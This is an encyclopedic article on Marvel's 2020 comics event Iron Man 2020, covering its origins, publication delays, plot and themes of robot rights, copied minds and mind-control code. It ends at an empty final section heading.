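# Iron Man 2020: Marvel's 2020 comics event about robot rights

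## What Iron Man 2020 is and what happens in it

*Iron Man 2020* is a comics event, a story told across several titles at once, that Marvel Comics published between January and August 2020. Dan Slott and Christos Gage wrote the six-issue main series and Pete Woods drew it. Twelve tie-in issues tell side stories. Iron Man is usually Tony Stark, an inventor and company owner who fights in powered armour. Here his brother Arno has taken the company and the Iron Man name from him, and uses the company in his fight against an uprising of robots and other artificial intelligences who demand the same rights as humans.

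Tony grew himself a new body after a near-fatal injury and restored his mind from a digital backup. By the start of the event he believes he is only an artificial copy of the dead Tony, and he secretly directs the A.I. Army, the robot resistance, under the name Mark One. Arno Stark, the biological son of the couple who adopted Tony, spent most of his life confined by illness. He thinks he is destined to save the Earth from the Extinction Entity, a part-alien, part-machine being that he expects to use the planet's robots as its army. Machine Man, also known as Aaron Stack, is a robot with human feelings who commands the A.I. Army in the field. His partner Jocasta, a robot and longtime Avenger, argued for the rights of machines from a post inside Tony's company. Sunset Bain runs the rival firm Baintronics, is Arno's business partner, and treats artificial intelligences as property.

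Slott and Gage wanted Arno, the man in the armour, to seem less human than the robots he fights. Their script for issue 1 calls for him to be the most alien of all the characters and for the robots to be "mega-expressive", according to Fandom, a wiki written by comics readers.

### Where the idea came from

Arno Stark, the Iron Man of 2020, first appeared in 1984, 36 years before the event, in *Machine Man*, a four-issue series by the writer Tom DeFalco and the artists Herb Trimpe and Barry Windsor-Smith. 13th Dimension's *BURIED TREASURE* describes its setting as a brutal future 2020, where scavengers called the Midnight Wreckers find Machine Man switched off in a heap of refuse and repair him. His old enemy Bain hires Arno to deal with him. This first Arno is a villain with little to excuse him. Marvel's *Prepare for 'Iron Man 2020' with Arno Stark* recounts how he claims to have bought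 the rights to the Iron Man name and armour, then attacks a refuge called Sanctuary, where dozens of innocent people die. Machine Man hunts him down and beats him.

Jocasta was already Bain's servant in the 1984 story, a parallel that Marvel's *How 'Iron Man 2020' #1 Might Pave the Way for a Robo-Apocalypse* (2020) points out. She and Machine Man part at the end of that story. In the retelling by Major Spoilers (2014), her last act for him is to briefly turn Baintronics' systems against the police sensors so that he and the Wreckers can escape. In the 2020 event, by contrast, Bain and Arno use software to make her betray him. Comic Book Herald calls the 1984 series Slott's primary inspiration, and the credits page of the 2020 series thanks the three creators of the 1984 one.

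For almost thirty years, Arno was a character from a possible future who occasionally travelled back in time. He was Tony's nephew in some stories and a more distant cousin in others. In 2013, the writer Kieron Gillen created a second Arno, living in the present day of Marvel's main fictional world, for the storyline "The Secret Origin of Tony Stark". Gillen's first idea was that a robot called Recorder 451 had engineered Tony's genius before his birth. He told Uproxx in *Tony Stark’s ‘Secret Origin’ rewrites ‘Iron Man’s’ history* that this would have undermined the character, whose whole appeal is that he made himself. So Gillen made Tony adopted and made the engineered child a hidden brother. With 2020 approaching, he thought it was a good time to introduce an Arno Stark.

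This Arno's history explains much of what he does in the event. The robot Recorder 451 had planted in him the conviction that he must save the Earth from an unspecified threat. His father, Howard Stark, tried to counter the robot's genetic tampering with some of his own, and Marvel's *Who Is Arno Stark?* (2020) names that attempt as the likely cause of the wasting illness that put the boy in an iron lung. Arno eventually rewrote his own biology and appeared to have cured himself.

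Gillen deliberately filled the same storyline with robots. He said that Tony was a little prejudiced against them, and that being around them forces him to wonder whether he too is a device somebody built for a purpose. In Gillen's story, he is not. Slott returned to the question in *Tony Stark: Iron Man* (2018–2019), the nineteen-issue series that led into the event. In it, Tony founds a new company, Stark Unlimited, and appoints Jocasta its Chief Robotic Ethicist. He wants to take the feelings of artificial intelligences into account, partly because he has started to consider himself one.

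The other parts of the story develop more gradually, according to Marvel's *Everything You Need to Know About '2020'* (2020). A Baintronics dating app matches people with disguised robots, which steal their data and then attack them. Arno uncovers a major flaw in a plan to raise genetically engineered, unthinking cattle for beef. The affair ends messily, and he begins his partnership with Bain when he hires Baintronics to help clean up. He later copies the digital records of the personalities of his dead parents, Howard and Maria Stark, and uses them to bring his parents back. Jocasta goes to Arno for help in becoming more human.

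In issue 15 Tony says publicly that it is "quite possible" that he is an artificial intelligence. Arno uses the admission to strip him of his legal standing and takes over his assets, company and the Iron Man name. On New Year's Eve Arno puts on the armour and flies off to save all life on Earth. AIPT (2020), a comics review site, wrote that Slott had by then made a strong case for giving artificial intelligences the same respect and rights as humans. CBR reported that Slott had always planned to leave Iron Man with his twenty-fifth issue, and the six issues of the event brought him to that number.

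### How Marvel made and published it

Marvel first hinted at the event in its catalogue *Marvel Previews* at the end of December 2018, more than a year ahead. In *Marvel Comics Tease Iron Man 2020 in a Year's Time*, Rich Johnston recognised the words "2020 Approaches" and a logo with cogs as a reference to Arno, whose armour has cogs as its trademark. When Woods proposed a design without them, Slott replied that this would be like drawing Thor without the hammer.

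Marvel formally announced *Iron Man 2020* at New York Comic Con on 4 October 2019, according to the press release in AIPT's *NYCC ’19* (2019). In *NYCC 2019* (2019), Marvel promised questions about what it means to be an artificial intelligence, and executive editor Tom Brevoort promised a "big, sweeping, epic action movie".

Slott works in an old style that most of his colleagues have given up. He outlines the plot, the artist lays out and draws the pages, and the dialogue is written afterwards. In an article on a documentary about the process, Slott said that Woods pencils, inks and colours everything himself, and that Gage helps with the dialogue when deadlines are tight (Marvel, 2020). He also said that the creators in 1984 had picked 2020 as "a strange future year we would never ever reach".

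The pandemic disrupted the series' release schedule. Issue 1 came out on 15 January, according to Marvel's *Iron Man 2020 (2020) #1* (2020), and Marvel scheduled issue 3 for 4 March. At the start of April, Diamond, which distributed Marvel's comics to shops, stopped shipping new titles because of the pandemic. Its founder, Steve Geppi, told Fortune (2020) that this was the hardest decision he had ever made. Print comics returned on 27 May. Issue 4 came out on 24 June, according to Marvel's *Iron Man 2020 (2020) #4* (2020). Marvel had planned to publish the ending in June, but it came out on 26 August, according to Marvel's *Iron Man 2020 (2020) #6* (2020).

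Marvel released some tie-in issues digitally instead of in shops. Smash Pages' *Marvel to release several comics as ‘digital only’ May 13 + 20* (2020) listed the first issue of *2020 Ironheart* among the comics that Marvel would sell only as downloads until it collected them in books. According to The Beat's schedule, the third issue of *2020 Force Works* followed in the same form on 3 June and the second issue of *2020 Ironheart* on 17 June.

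The twelve tie-ins belong to six short series:

- *2020 Machine Man* (two issues), which Gage wrote, is about Machine Man's fight for Jocasta and against her, and about a forced upgrade that could kill him.
- *2020 Force Works* (three issues) has a team that the US government assembles to put down the uprising. Maria Hill commands it, and its members include Tony's friend James Rhodes, who fights as War Machine.
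- *2020 Rescue* (two issues) sends Pepper Potts, another old friend of Tony's, after the genetic samples that his allies will need to restore his body.
- *2020 iWolverine* (two issues), by Larry Hama, stars Albert, an android double of the hero Wolverine, and Elsie-Dee, an android bomb in the shape of a little girl.
- *2020 Ironheart* (two issues) features a younger hero in armour, and its plot runs into *Outlawed*, a separate Marvel storyline.
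- *2020 Iron Age* (one issue) collects short stories by DeFalco, Christopher Cantwell and Fonda Lee from other points of view on the revolt.

### The plot

According to Fandom's synopses, issue 1 opens with Arno waking from a nightmare about the Extinction Entity. As Iron Man, he breaks up a hostage-taking by robots who want to free construction machines from slavery. To provoke the A.I. Army, he and Bain buy a robot factory and blow it up on camera while it is producing new artificial intelligences. Machine Man retaliates with a bomb at a hospital, where he will let everyone leave except the maternity ward. Arno has to choose between catching Machine Man and removing the bomb. He carries the bomb into orbit, and Machine Man escapes to the Thirteenth Floor, a hidden robot refuge made of solid light, where Mark One tells a cheering crowd that he is wholly A.I.

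The robots free one another with Un-Inhibitors, devices that override any control over a robot's will. In issue 2 Arno captures one and reverse-engineers it to create the submission code, software that makes any robot obey humans. Jocasta is an early victim. Mark One raids Bain Tower to stop a worldwide broadcast of the code, but the broadcast is also bait, and Jocasta lures Machine Man away. In issue 3 Arno defeats Mark One and asks him to join the defence against the Entity, but Mark One refuses. While a crowd of robots marches on the tower, Mark One wrecks the transmission dish, and Arno shoots him off the roof.

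Friday, an artificial intelligence loyal to Tony, pulls his mind into the Thirteenth Floor as he falls. In issue 4 she confronts him with holograms of himself at different ages until he accepts that he has been Tony all along. TV Tropes' *Iron Man 2020 (Event)* and Fandom both identify her as the robots' secret informant. Arno has decided that humans are harder to manage than robots and plans to control their minds. When Bain objects, he reveals that she is an artificial duplicate he used to replace the real Bain.

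The roboticist Andy Bhang has by now removed the submission code from Jocasta. In issue 5 she uses it to disable Bain's duplicate, Tony's friends restore his body, and he overpowers Arno on a space station. Arno then believes the Extinction Entity has arrived, but it is a delusion, a symptom of the old illness, which will kill him within the year. In issue 6 he destroys the Entity in a simulation by letting it absorb him. Tony has sealed him inside a suit of virtual armour that keeps him alive and lets him believe he saved the world. Jocasta uses the code to make Bain's duplicate confess Baintronics' crimes to Congress and take the blame for the uprising, which ends the revolt. Tony gives the company's headquarters to Bhang and goes back to being Iron Man.

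## The case for controlling the robots and the case for freeing them

Marvel presented both cases when it announced the event. It wrote that artificial intelligences "present a clear and present danger to humanity", and in the next sentence described the robots as battling for their rights. Brevoort, quoted in Smash Pages' *‘Iron Man 2020’ is coming, of course, in 2020* (2019), connected the series with the "larger themes" of Slott's whole run. In the story, Arno and Bain both want to control the machines, Arno because he thinks they endanger the Earth and Bain because she owns them. Jocasta and Machine Man both want to free them but quarrel about how to do it.

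### Arno's argument from the coming threat

Arno's argument starts from a dream. In Fandom's retelling of issue 1, the planet-sized Extinction Entity looms over the Earth and drives its tendrils into it. It announces that it will consume the life forms humanity has created, and then humanity. According to the script, Arno has the dream more and more often. Once awake, he looks for confirmation. Neither the Stark Space Station nor his deep-space satellites have detected a threat, but he notices a barely perceptible rise in background radiation and concludes that the creature is on its way, perhaps months or weeks from arriving.

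Arno believes the Entity would use the robots as its army. While putting on his armour, he theorises that they are rebelling because they unconsciously sense the Entity's approach. If he is right, the revolt is an early sign of the invasion, and he has to subdue the robots before the Entity can use them.

Arno says he does not want to destroy the robots. According to Fandom's synopsis of the event, he tells Mark One in issue 3 that he means to unite humans and robots against the Entity, and that the submission code is only the path of least resistance. This is his strongest argument, because the creature in the dream consumes artificial life first. The robots therefore have as much to gain from its defeat as anyone, and Arno can present their obedience as necessary for everyone's survival. In its breakdown of issue 1, Marvel wrote that he "may be correct" about the threat. The ending shows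 that he is wrong, but readers in January 2020 could not know that.

They could, however, see how thin the evidence was. One faint reading confirms a belief that an alien robot planted in Arno before he was born. He has no evidence for his theory that a monster is stirring up the robots' rebellion. A sceptical reader may notice that this theory is convenient for him, because it makes the robots' complaints about slavery only symptoms, which he need not answer.

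Arno does not try to win over the robots at the construction site. Life Model Decoys, robot doubles of the spymaster Nick Fury, are holding the site's operator at gunpoint. When one declares that robots have the right to live free or die, Arno shoots its head off and, in the script, tells it that it has the right to nothing. He orders the others to comply or be melted into slag, then blasts the lift in which they are escaping with the construction robots. A reporter points out to a worker that not even parts of the robots remain, but the worker shrugs this off because they are replaceable. AIPT's reviewer came away from the issue thinking that Arno wanted to kill all machines, which seems at odds with recruiting allies.

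The factory bombing does more harm to Arno's case. Bain tells the cameras that nobody should make more artificial intelligences while they may threaten humanity. Arno says the A.I. Army has left them no choice, and presses the detonator. Once the cameras are off, Bain asks whether the show was too dramatic and too expensive. Arno answers that it had to provoke the robots and make them reckless. He finds them predictable and emotional, almost like humans.

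Arno's trap works only if the robots care about their own kind, so he relies on feelings that his argument ignores. The trap also creates the kind of danger he says he is preventing. The bomb at the hospital appears two days later, and Arno boasts to Machine Man about drawing him out.

Officers raid the Uncanny Valley, a bar where robots meet. The *Iron Man 2020 #1 Review* from Comics: The Gathering quotes their shout of "Show me your papers! Who owns you?" and says the dialogue makes it clear who is good and who is evil. A robot bolts past the officers. Arno lands on it from the air and realises that it ran to distract them while the other patrons escaped. He keeps it under his boot and demands the name of the A.I. Army's leader, but it refuses to answer. The robot acts like a captured member of a resistance movement, and nothing in its behaviour suggests that it is under an alien's influence.

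Arno's treatment of his resurrected parents also counts against him. He keeps them indoors, and when they ask at breakfast to go outside, he wonders somewhat sarcastically what kind of monster would confine a loved one for so long. Comics: The Gathering interprets this as revenge for his own isolated childhood, and as one of the casual acts of villainy that Slott and Gage use to undercut a man who is sure his cause is just.

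They planned that effect, including the contrast with the expressive robots. The script, included in the digital director's cut of issue 1, puts Arno "somewhere in the scale of" Spock from *Star Trek* and the BBC's Sherlock Holmes. He does not understand people, and his parents are meant to look at him with both pride and fear. The Awesome Android, one of the robots, wears a tablet around his neck that shows his mood in emojis.

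The robots' expressive faces won over AIPT's reviewer, who expected readers to be surprised to find themselves siding with the robots and compared these outcasts with the X-Men, Marvel's persecuted mutants. But the faces have no bearing on whether an invasion is coming. The weak evidence for one and the bait at the factory are stronger arguments against Arno's reasoning.

### Bain's argument from ownership

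Bain does not need the Entity. Her company, Baintronics, has absorbed Stark Unlimited, and she walks through the building deciding which equipment to keep. The roboticist Bhang and his colleague Dr. Shapiro, a talking cat, stop her and remind her that they agreed to stay through the merger because they were promised access to Jocasta. Bain replies that Jocasta is Baintronics' property.

When they protest, she kneels down and takes off Shapiro's collar, and he immediately behaves like an ordinary cat. Bain says this confirms her suspicion that "Dr. Shapiro" is an artificial intelligence inside the collar and that the cat only carries it. She mocks Bhang for making friends with a collar and tells him it is time to draw a line between humans and A.I. and to stop making everything so personal.

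Her general argument is that a manufactured thing belongs to whoever made or bought it, and that a human's fondness for it does not change its status. The law in the story supports her. MEAWW's *'Iron Man 2020' #1 Review* (2020) notes that she and Arno treat Jocasta and Shapiro as if they owned them, which legally they now do. A businessman in the first issue of *2020 iWolverine* reasons the same way. According to Hollywood Entertainment News' *The House of AIdeas*, he tells Albert that he took a sentient machine apart because he owned her parts and was within his rights.

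Bain also has a commercial motive. According to Marvel's profile of Arno, he and Bain see artificial intelligences as competition in the workforce, engineered workers who could excel where human bodies fall short.

The collar scene is less conclusive than Bain makes it look, because it shows where Shapiro's mind is housed, not that he lacks one. Removing a person's brain wouldn't show that the person never had a mind either. AIPT's reviewer saw a "poor kitty" that wants to talk, while Bain assures the onlookers that it never did. Shapiro also keeps acting on his own initiative, unlike ordinary office equipment. In issue 4, he learns that Arno plans to control human minds and tells Friday. The same issue reveals that Bain is an artificial duplicate, which puts her on the machine side of the line she wants to draw.

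Tony has already lost his company to this way of thinking. In a montage of news broadcasts, Bain dismisses him as a simulation and says that what matters is the real Tony's spirit, which lives on at Stark Unlimited. Behind her, two robots finish putting up a sign that identifies the firm as a division of Baintronics. On another channel, Janet Van Dyne, who fights as the Wasp, insists that people stop calling Tony an "it". In the first draft of that scene, she only wanted to make clear that she had nothing to do with him. With the change, a human speaks for the opposing view early in the story.

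### Jocasta's reform and Machine Man's anger

The case for freeing the robots predates the revolt. Jocasta starts work as an ethicist in the first issue of *Tony Stark: Iron Man*, in June 2018, and Bleeding Cool's *Advance Review* (2018) compared her with L3-37, the droid who campaigns for droid rights in the *Star Wars* film *Solo*. L3-37's campaign fails, since the films set later still show people selling droids and using them for spare parts. The reviewer, Rich Johnston, thought the comic would be "clumsy and erroneous" as an allegory of slavery. He preferred to read it as a story about people learning to take seriously a concern that at first sounds laughable.

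Jocasta's strategy depends on that kind of learning. She works inside a human company, on good terms with its owner, and tries to change how it treats machines. Her partner has no patience for this, and the two come to blows in issue 3, published that August.

The cause is the eScape, a virtual world that Tony is testing. Players enter it through a mask like Iron Man's and can be anyone they please, among artificial characters who could pass for human. While helping with the test, Jocasta reflects that she is herself a sort of non-player character, a game character run by the computer, but this does not turn her against the project. Screen Rant's *Iron Man Accused of 'Robo-Cultural Appropriation'* reports that Machine Man calls the eScape an "abomination" and accuses Tony of appropriating robot culture.

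The charge depends on robots having a culture, and the issue gives them one. It introduces the Uncanny Valley, a secret bar for robots only. Some machines have begun to avoid humans altogether. Machine Man spends nearly all his time among other machines and refuses the synthetic flesh that would make him look more human. In Slott and Gage's script for the event, he goes further, rejecting "Aaron Stack" as his "fleshbag name" and saying that his friends call him X-51.

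In *Is Iron Man Appropriating Robo-Culture?*, Johnston asked whether the accusation could still hold if Tony were secretly an artificial life form. The question is fair, because by Machine Man's own standard Tony might then belong to the community whose culture he is accused of appropriating.

Machine Man then damages his case when he starts wiping out the artificial inhabitants of the eScape. He gets in through Tony's head of security, Bethany Cabe, whom someone is manipulating. He believes the inhabitants are "dancing for humans amusement", according to Geek Vibes Nation, and would rather they die than be slaves. His war cry is "Cyberspace is for Cyber-People!" The last player left in the game, who turns out to be Jocasta in a human body, stops him.

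His accusation against Tony makes sense only if the characters in the game are persons, since otherwise nobody was enslaved and he had nothing to avenge. But if they are persons, by destroying them he killed the people he came to save, without asking whether they wanted saving. Geek Vibes Nation's reviewer still found his motives the most understandable of any villain in the series so far, "even if he is insane".

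Jocasta protects the game's inhabitants and keeps her job, and Tony even finds the attack useful for improving the eScape. Afterwards they discuss whether he may have lost his soul when he became partly artificial. Screen Rant sees the choice between separation and integration as central to the story, and at this stage integration looks wiser.

The weakness of her position is that it depends entirely on one sympathetic employer. Her title gives her a say in how Stark Unlimited treats machines, but no rights that would survive a change of owner. Once Arno and Bain take over, she is a company asset, and they install the submission code in her. Machine Man's distrust of humans had seemed like prejudice in 2018, but the takeover makes it seem farsighted. AIPT's reviewer thought Arno had given him good reason to go back to hating humans.

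### The language of liberation and the bomb at the hospital

By January 2020 the robots talk like an army of liberation. The Decoys at the construction site say they have come to free their "robo-brothers" everywhere from slavery. At headquarters, Machine Man tells his troops that they are outnumbered but have steel in their spines and right on their side. The decapitated Decoy in the audience takes its injury lightly, because Mark can make it a new head.

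Their best argument is the Un-Inhibitor's effect on H.E.R.B.I.E., a small, helpful robot who belongs to the Fantastic Four, a family of superheroes, and has never seemed to mind. As soon as he is rid of his inhibitor chip, he flies gleefully round the room and curses them. He then joins the liberation raids and recruits other robots, introducing himself as a robot "with sass". Comics: The Gathering's *Iron Man 2020 #2 Review* treats that scene as comic relief.

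Hollywood Entertainment News finds the joke horrifying on reflection, because perhaps nearly every artificial intelligence in decades of Marvel comics was sentient all along and unable to say so. This possibility challenges the basis of the case for control. Owners can usually answer a charge of slavery by pointing to servants who never complain, but a machine's silence is no evidence of consent if someone built or modified it to be silent. Finding out whether it consents requires removing the control and then asking.

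The police send a robot to disarm the hospital bomb. It is a small machine on tank treads, described in the script as "very real-world looking". Machine Man talks to it through the bomb, and it admits that it does not want to do this job. He comes out, tells it that it can quit, and cradles it in his arms. In the script, the robot mentions that a remote control steers it, and he disables the remote. Afterwards he takes it up to the Thirteenth Floor. When it objects that humans do not put thirteenth floors in their buildings, he agrees and says that the robots put this one in.

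The gentlest scene in the issue takes place beside a bomb that Machine Man is using to threaten newborn children. He bases his terms on the factory, saying that if humans want to discontinue new models of robots, he will discontinue new models of humans. Arno tries to warn him of the greater threat, but Machine Man snaps his fingers and starts a two-minute countdown. When Arno gives up the chase to carry the bomb away, Machine Man says that Arno blinked.

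How similar the two attacks are depends on whether the machines in the factory were already persons. If they were, Arno killed newly made persons on camera, while Machine Man only threatened to kill babies. If they were goods, Arno destroyed his own property and Machine Man took babies hostage. Fandom's synopsis describes the machines as still in production, so it is unclear whether any of them could think yet. Even if they were persons, the babies had done nothing to the robots, and Arno's crime did not justify one against them.

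According to Hollywood Entertainment News, Machine Man later claimed he was bluffing. But the bomb was real, and it exploded in orbit with enough force to singe Arno's armour. At best, Machine Man gambled that Arno would put the babies first. Arno did, which is the most decent thing he does in the issue.

In their script, Slott and Gage explain that they put two villains, Quasimodo and Machinesmith, beside the robots' general so that readers would ask whether he had become a villain too. They make Mark One ambiguous as well. The script has him address the robots like Robin Hood among his Merry Men, but the last panel closes in on his face in a "Kubrick stare", the look from under lowered brows that Stanley Kubrick gave his madmen. Comics: The Gathering considers some of the combatants more right than others and says "everybody's at least a little bit wrong".

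### What the tie-ins add to the argument

*2020 Force Works* gives the state's version of the case for control: its government team treats the uprising as terrorism.

*2020 Machine Man* tests whether its hero can live up to his own cause. He deserts his post to rescue Jocasta because, according to Comic Watch's *Machine Man 2020 #1*, he loves her and hates to see her without free will. She leads him into an ambush by the earlier robots of his series, which Arno has revived and controls. He had believed they were all dead because, as Bleeding Cool's *Jocasta Fights Machine Man 2020 With Continuity* recounts, their makers had destroyed every model but him with bombs in their brains.

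Machine Man wants to free the controlled robots, but they attack so fiercely that he has to fight them instead. He gets away with only Jocasta's head. The story shows that control turns victims into soldiers and makes their liberators hurt them, a harm Arno leaves out of his argument. The same issue includes a second story, by DeFalco, set in a future where the robot revolution has taken over. According to AIPT's *Machine Man 2020 #1 Review*, the pairing raised the stakes of the main plot.

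DeFalco also wrote a story for *2020 Iron Age* in which machines are given a sense of pain to stop them from rebelling. The idea deserved more space. AIPT found it interesting but thought the dialogue was flat. Anyone who uses pain to control machines concedes that they can suffer, which makes Bain's comparison of them to equipment hard to defend.

The most useful of the tie-ins is "Robot of Conviction", Fonda Lee's story in the same issue, because it comes close to testing Arno's theory. It is set in a military laboratory in Siberia where robots work alongside humans and some quietly wish they could join the uprising. Instead, a robot named Alkhema arrives to free them. The villain Ultron built her as a bride, as he had earlier built Jocasta, and she now leads a cult that reveres her as the Mother Prophet. According to CBR, she strips out the programming that keeps the local robots subservient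 and offers them a place in her army. She considers Machine Man's movement small-minded because it only asks for equality. She intends to exterminate humanity, and wants the laboratory's chemical weapons so that she can do it painfully.

Alkhema frees other machines in order to turn them on the human race, much as Arno fears the Entity will. She kills the humans around her, and her followers seem to believe sincerely in what she preaches, which supports Arno's view. But a security robot uses the free will she has just given him to decide against her. He sets off an explosion that destroys the base, the weapons and himself, and only Alkhema survives. Arno assumes that free robots will follow whoever calls them to war, but this one could refuse Alkhema only because she had freed him.

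## How the story answers: copies, obedience and the ending

The two sides disagree about whether a copied mind is a person, whether anyone may make a mind obedient, and whether the Extinction Entity is coming. The comic settles these questions mostly through its plot, and its characters seldom debate them.

### Tony and the other copies

Tony's doubts about himself become public in issue 15 of *Tony Stark: Iron Man*, written by Slott and Jim Zub, when Tony testifies to Congress about a disaster in the eScape, his virtual world. Marvel recounts that a villain called the Controller used printers and drones at a Baintronics factory to give real weapons to players, who thought they were only playing cowboys. According to *Tony Stark*, a review of the issue by Comics: The Gathering, the turning point comes when a hostile senator brings up artificial intelligence. Tony's honest answers show how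 unclear the law on machine rights is, and he admits that he may be a machine himself. According to Black Nerd Problems' *Am I Robot?*, the hearing then brings in an earlier A.I. version of Tony and becomes a debate on robot ethics.

Tony has good reason to wonder, because years before he regrew his body, he had already wiped his memory and restored it from an older copy. Later in issue 15, he fights the android Vision and the hero Wonder Man, whom an enemy has fused into one opponent. To win, Tony sets off an electromagnetic pulse, knowing that it will destroy the artificial copy of himself inside his armour. The pulse shuts him down too, but he reboots, and afterwards he calls himself "a rebooted copy of a copy of a copy". Black Nerd Problems thought that destroying the artificial copy proved Jocasta right about how carelessly he treats artificial intelligences.

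Comics: The Gathering described Vision and Wonder Man as ideal guests for a discussion of duplication and resurrection, but welcomed the writers' decision to stage a fight instead. The fight makes the issue livelier but leaves Tony's question open, and Arno soon answers it for him.

In issue 1, Arno tells a reporter that the real Tony is dead, that the present one is a biological construct with an artificial mind, and that somebody had to reclaim the family legacy. He conflates the claim that this man is not Tony with the claim that he is not a person. The first would be enough to take the company, since even a human with all of Tony's memories would have no right to Tony's property. But only the second could justify treating him as a thing. The construct, Mark One, accepts that he is not Tony but rejects the claim that he is not a person. He tells the robots that he is an echo of Tony, "one-hundred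 percent A.I.", and still demands freedom.

Arno applies his rule selectively. TV Tropes points out that he dismisses Tony's backup as a fake but restores his own parents from backups out of sentiment. James Rhodes is also an awkward case for him, because the process that revived Tony brought Rhodes back from the dead, yet Rhodes keeps his name and fights for the government in Force Works.

The story gives its answer in issue 4, where Friday shows the comatose Tony his past selves. Monkeys Fighting Robots' *IRON MAN 2020 #4 Builds Towards Greatness* highlights scenes of him first putting on the armour and of the Avengers first assembling. The lettering suggests that one of the Tonys who speak comes from his years of heavy drinking. The figures merge into him, and he accepts that he has been Tony all along.

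The idea behind this scene is what philosophers call psychological continuity, which holds that a person survives as long as their memory and character carry on, whatever happens to the body. The usual objection is that a mind can be copied twice. Both copies would have the same memories and an equal claim to be the original, but they cannot both be the same person.

The comic contains such a case but does not discuss it. Bain's duplicate resembles Bain so closely that she does not know she is a duplicate until Arno tells her. The real Bain is still alive at that point, in stasis. By the test that makes Tony count as Tony, the duplicate also has a claim to be Bain. In issue 5, the duplicate disintegrates the original because she dislikes competition. Tony never faces such a rival, partly because he destroyed the copy in his armour.

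Friday is an odd choice to teach Tony that he is still himself. She was deleted in the earlier series, and in its eleventh issue Jocasta persuaded Tony not to restore her from a backup by arguing that the result would be a different being. Friday returns when Tony rebuilds the eScape for the robots, but if Jocasta was right, this is not the same Friday he lost.

Then, in issue 5, Tony's friends put him into a machine that uses DNA samples from his parents to replace his artificial cells, and they load his mind into the repaired body. If his memories already made him Tony, this should change nothing about who he is. He needs a working body because Arno has mortally wounded the old one, but the robots get by with manufactured parts, and his friends go to great trouble to make his human. A human body would also deprive Arno of his legal argument. That is a sensible precaution, but it accepts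 Arno's standard, since it protects Tony from being called a machine by making him less like one.

Marvel's publicity treated Tony's body as important. On 12 June, before issue 4 was out, Marvel's *The Armored Avenger Goes Back to Basics in New 'Iron Man' Series* (2020) promised to put "the MAN back in Iron Man". Bleeding Cool's *Marvel Launches New Iron Man #1 by Christopher Cantwell and CAFU* guessed from that announcement that Tony would be "a proper man again". Marvel's *Iron Man 2020 (2020) #5* (2020) still asked whether this was "the REAL Tony", a month after issue 4 had confirmed that it was. When the new body arrived in issue 5, the critic William Tucker's *'Iron Man 2020', Issue #5* (2020) described Tony as "quite literally reborn". The next series needed a human hero, which may explain the new body better than anything in the plot.

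*2020 Ironheart*, by Vita Ayala, Danny Lore and the artist David Messina, presents a harder case than Tony's. Its hero, Riri Williams, works with N.A.T.A.L.I.E., an artificial intelligence based on her dead best friend. According to the publisher's summary in Comic Book Roundup's *2020 Ironheart #1*, the crackdown Arno is paying for threatens to separate them. Tony's mind came from a recording of his own, whereas N.A.T.A.L.I.E. is only modelled on Riri's friend. She therefore has a much weaker claim to be a continuation of the dead girl, and would need rights as a new person.

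Nearly every robot in the A.I. Army is in the same position. Machine Man is not a copy of any human, so he gains nothing from the discovery that Mark One was Tony all along. The series could have used N.A.T.A.L.I.E. to ask what such a mind deserves. Reviewers of the first issue mainly found tense conversations, and one found a debate about the role of superheroes. Issue 4 of the main series also drops the question, because once Mark One turns out to be Tony, nobody has to decide whether a copy of him would have been a person.

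### The submission code

The robots' own technology makes the submission code possible. Arno gets an Un-Inhibitor during an A.I. Army raid on a car maker's testing site and reverses its purpose. Presumably, a device that can remove any restriction must reach the part of the mind where restrictions take effect, so it can also add new ones there. Arno plans to send the code out over the internet, which would let him rewrite almost every artificial intelligence on Earth.

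A pirated video of Jocasta shows the robots what it does. She is polite and happily carries out humiliating orders. When Arno asks how she feels, she thanks him profusely for asking. Comics: The Gathering called the scene "chilling" and thought it gave an otherwise jokey issue some depth.

Jocasta's thanks don't prove that she consented, just as H.E.R.B.I.E.'s long silence didn't prove that he did. His inhibitor chip kept him from expressing his resentment, but the code goes further and seems to leave her with none.

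Arno harms Jocasta by replacing her judgement with his own, even if she is content while his code is running. The comic does not consider the defence that it is hard to say who suffers if she is content, but the best answer to it is what she wants without the code. She went to Arno for help in becoming more human, and he made her more compliant. While the code is running, he uses her to trap the robot who loves her. As soon as Bhang removes it, her contentment ends and she joins the attack on Arno's headquarters.

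Arno treats his parents the same way, though with a better excuse. He grew their new bodies from his own DNA, the only template he had, and they inherited his disease. According to TV Tropes, he keeps them indoors because of the disease, which makes the confinement look less like revenge. In issue 4 they get out into the city and die of the illness, and Arno decides to build them new bodies.

In the same issue, Arno turns to controlling human minds. Bain, who accepted controlling machines, objects to this, and Arno reveals that he replaced the real Bain when she came to him to have a facial scar healed. Tucker (2020), in *'Iron Man 2020' Issue #4*, wrote that the theme of control reaches "a terrifying height" in this issue.

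Arno's turn against humans is the comic's strongest argument against the code. He justified making robots obey by pointing to the emergency, which gives him the same reason to control humans. Readers who object only when he turns on humans have to explain why the same treatment was acceptable for Jocasta, and the only explanation in the story is Bain's claim that machines are property.

### The threat and the simulation

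Arno's whole case still depends on the Entity. In issue 3 he tries to win Tony over with their restored parents present, and Comic Crusaders' *IRON MAN 2020 #3 (OF 6)* reports that Tony replies that the creature is no real threat. At the end of issue 5 it seems to arrive. Tony then admits that Arno was right, offers to help, and wraps him in holographic Virtual Armor, apparently to repair Arno's damaged suit. Earth's heroes join the battle. Arno lets the Entity absorb him, and it explodes because he is a human who is "more A.I. at heart".

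The battle never really took place. According to Fandom, the brothers never left the space station, and the armour put Arno into the eScape, where Friday ran a simulation with a happy ending. Arno had only suppressed the symptoms of his childhood illness, and when the illness returned, it caused the delusion.

The Entity turns out not to exist, so Arno is wrong about the facts and the story doesn't need to address the harder question of whether a real threat would have justified enslaving the robots. Even then, the robots would have had a complaint against him, and Tony could have argued that free robots would make better allies, or that some things are wrong even in an emergency.

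A robot planted Arno's sense of mission in him before he was born, so he too has spent his life carrying out a purpose that someone else installed. The ending does not address this irony, and Tony does not try to free him from that purpose. According to TV Tropes, Tony has no time to talk Arno out of his delusion before Arno enslaves humanity, and since Arno has less than a year to live, a comforting illusion seems the least cruel way to stop him.

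Tony's choice resembles the submission code because he too manages another mind without its consent. But Arno still makes his own decisions, including the one to sacrifice himself, though in a false world. Tony was clearly justified in stopping him, but deceiving him for the rest of his life is harder to defend, since Tony could have told him the truth once Arno was harmless. Tucker (2020), in *'Iron Man 2020,' Issue #6*, found Arno's fate "abrupt and unfinished".

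### The confession and what the robots gain

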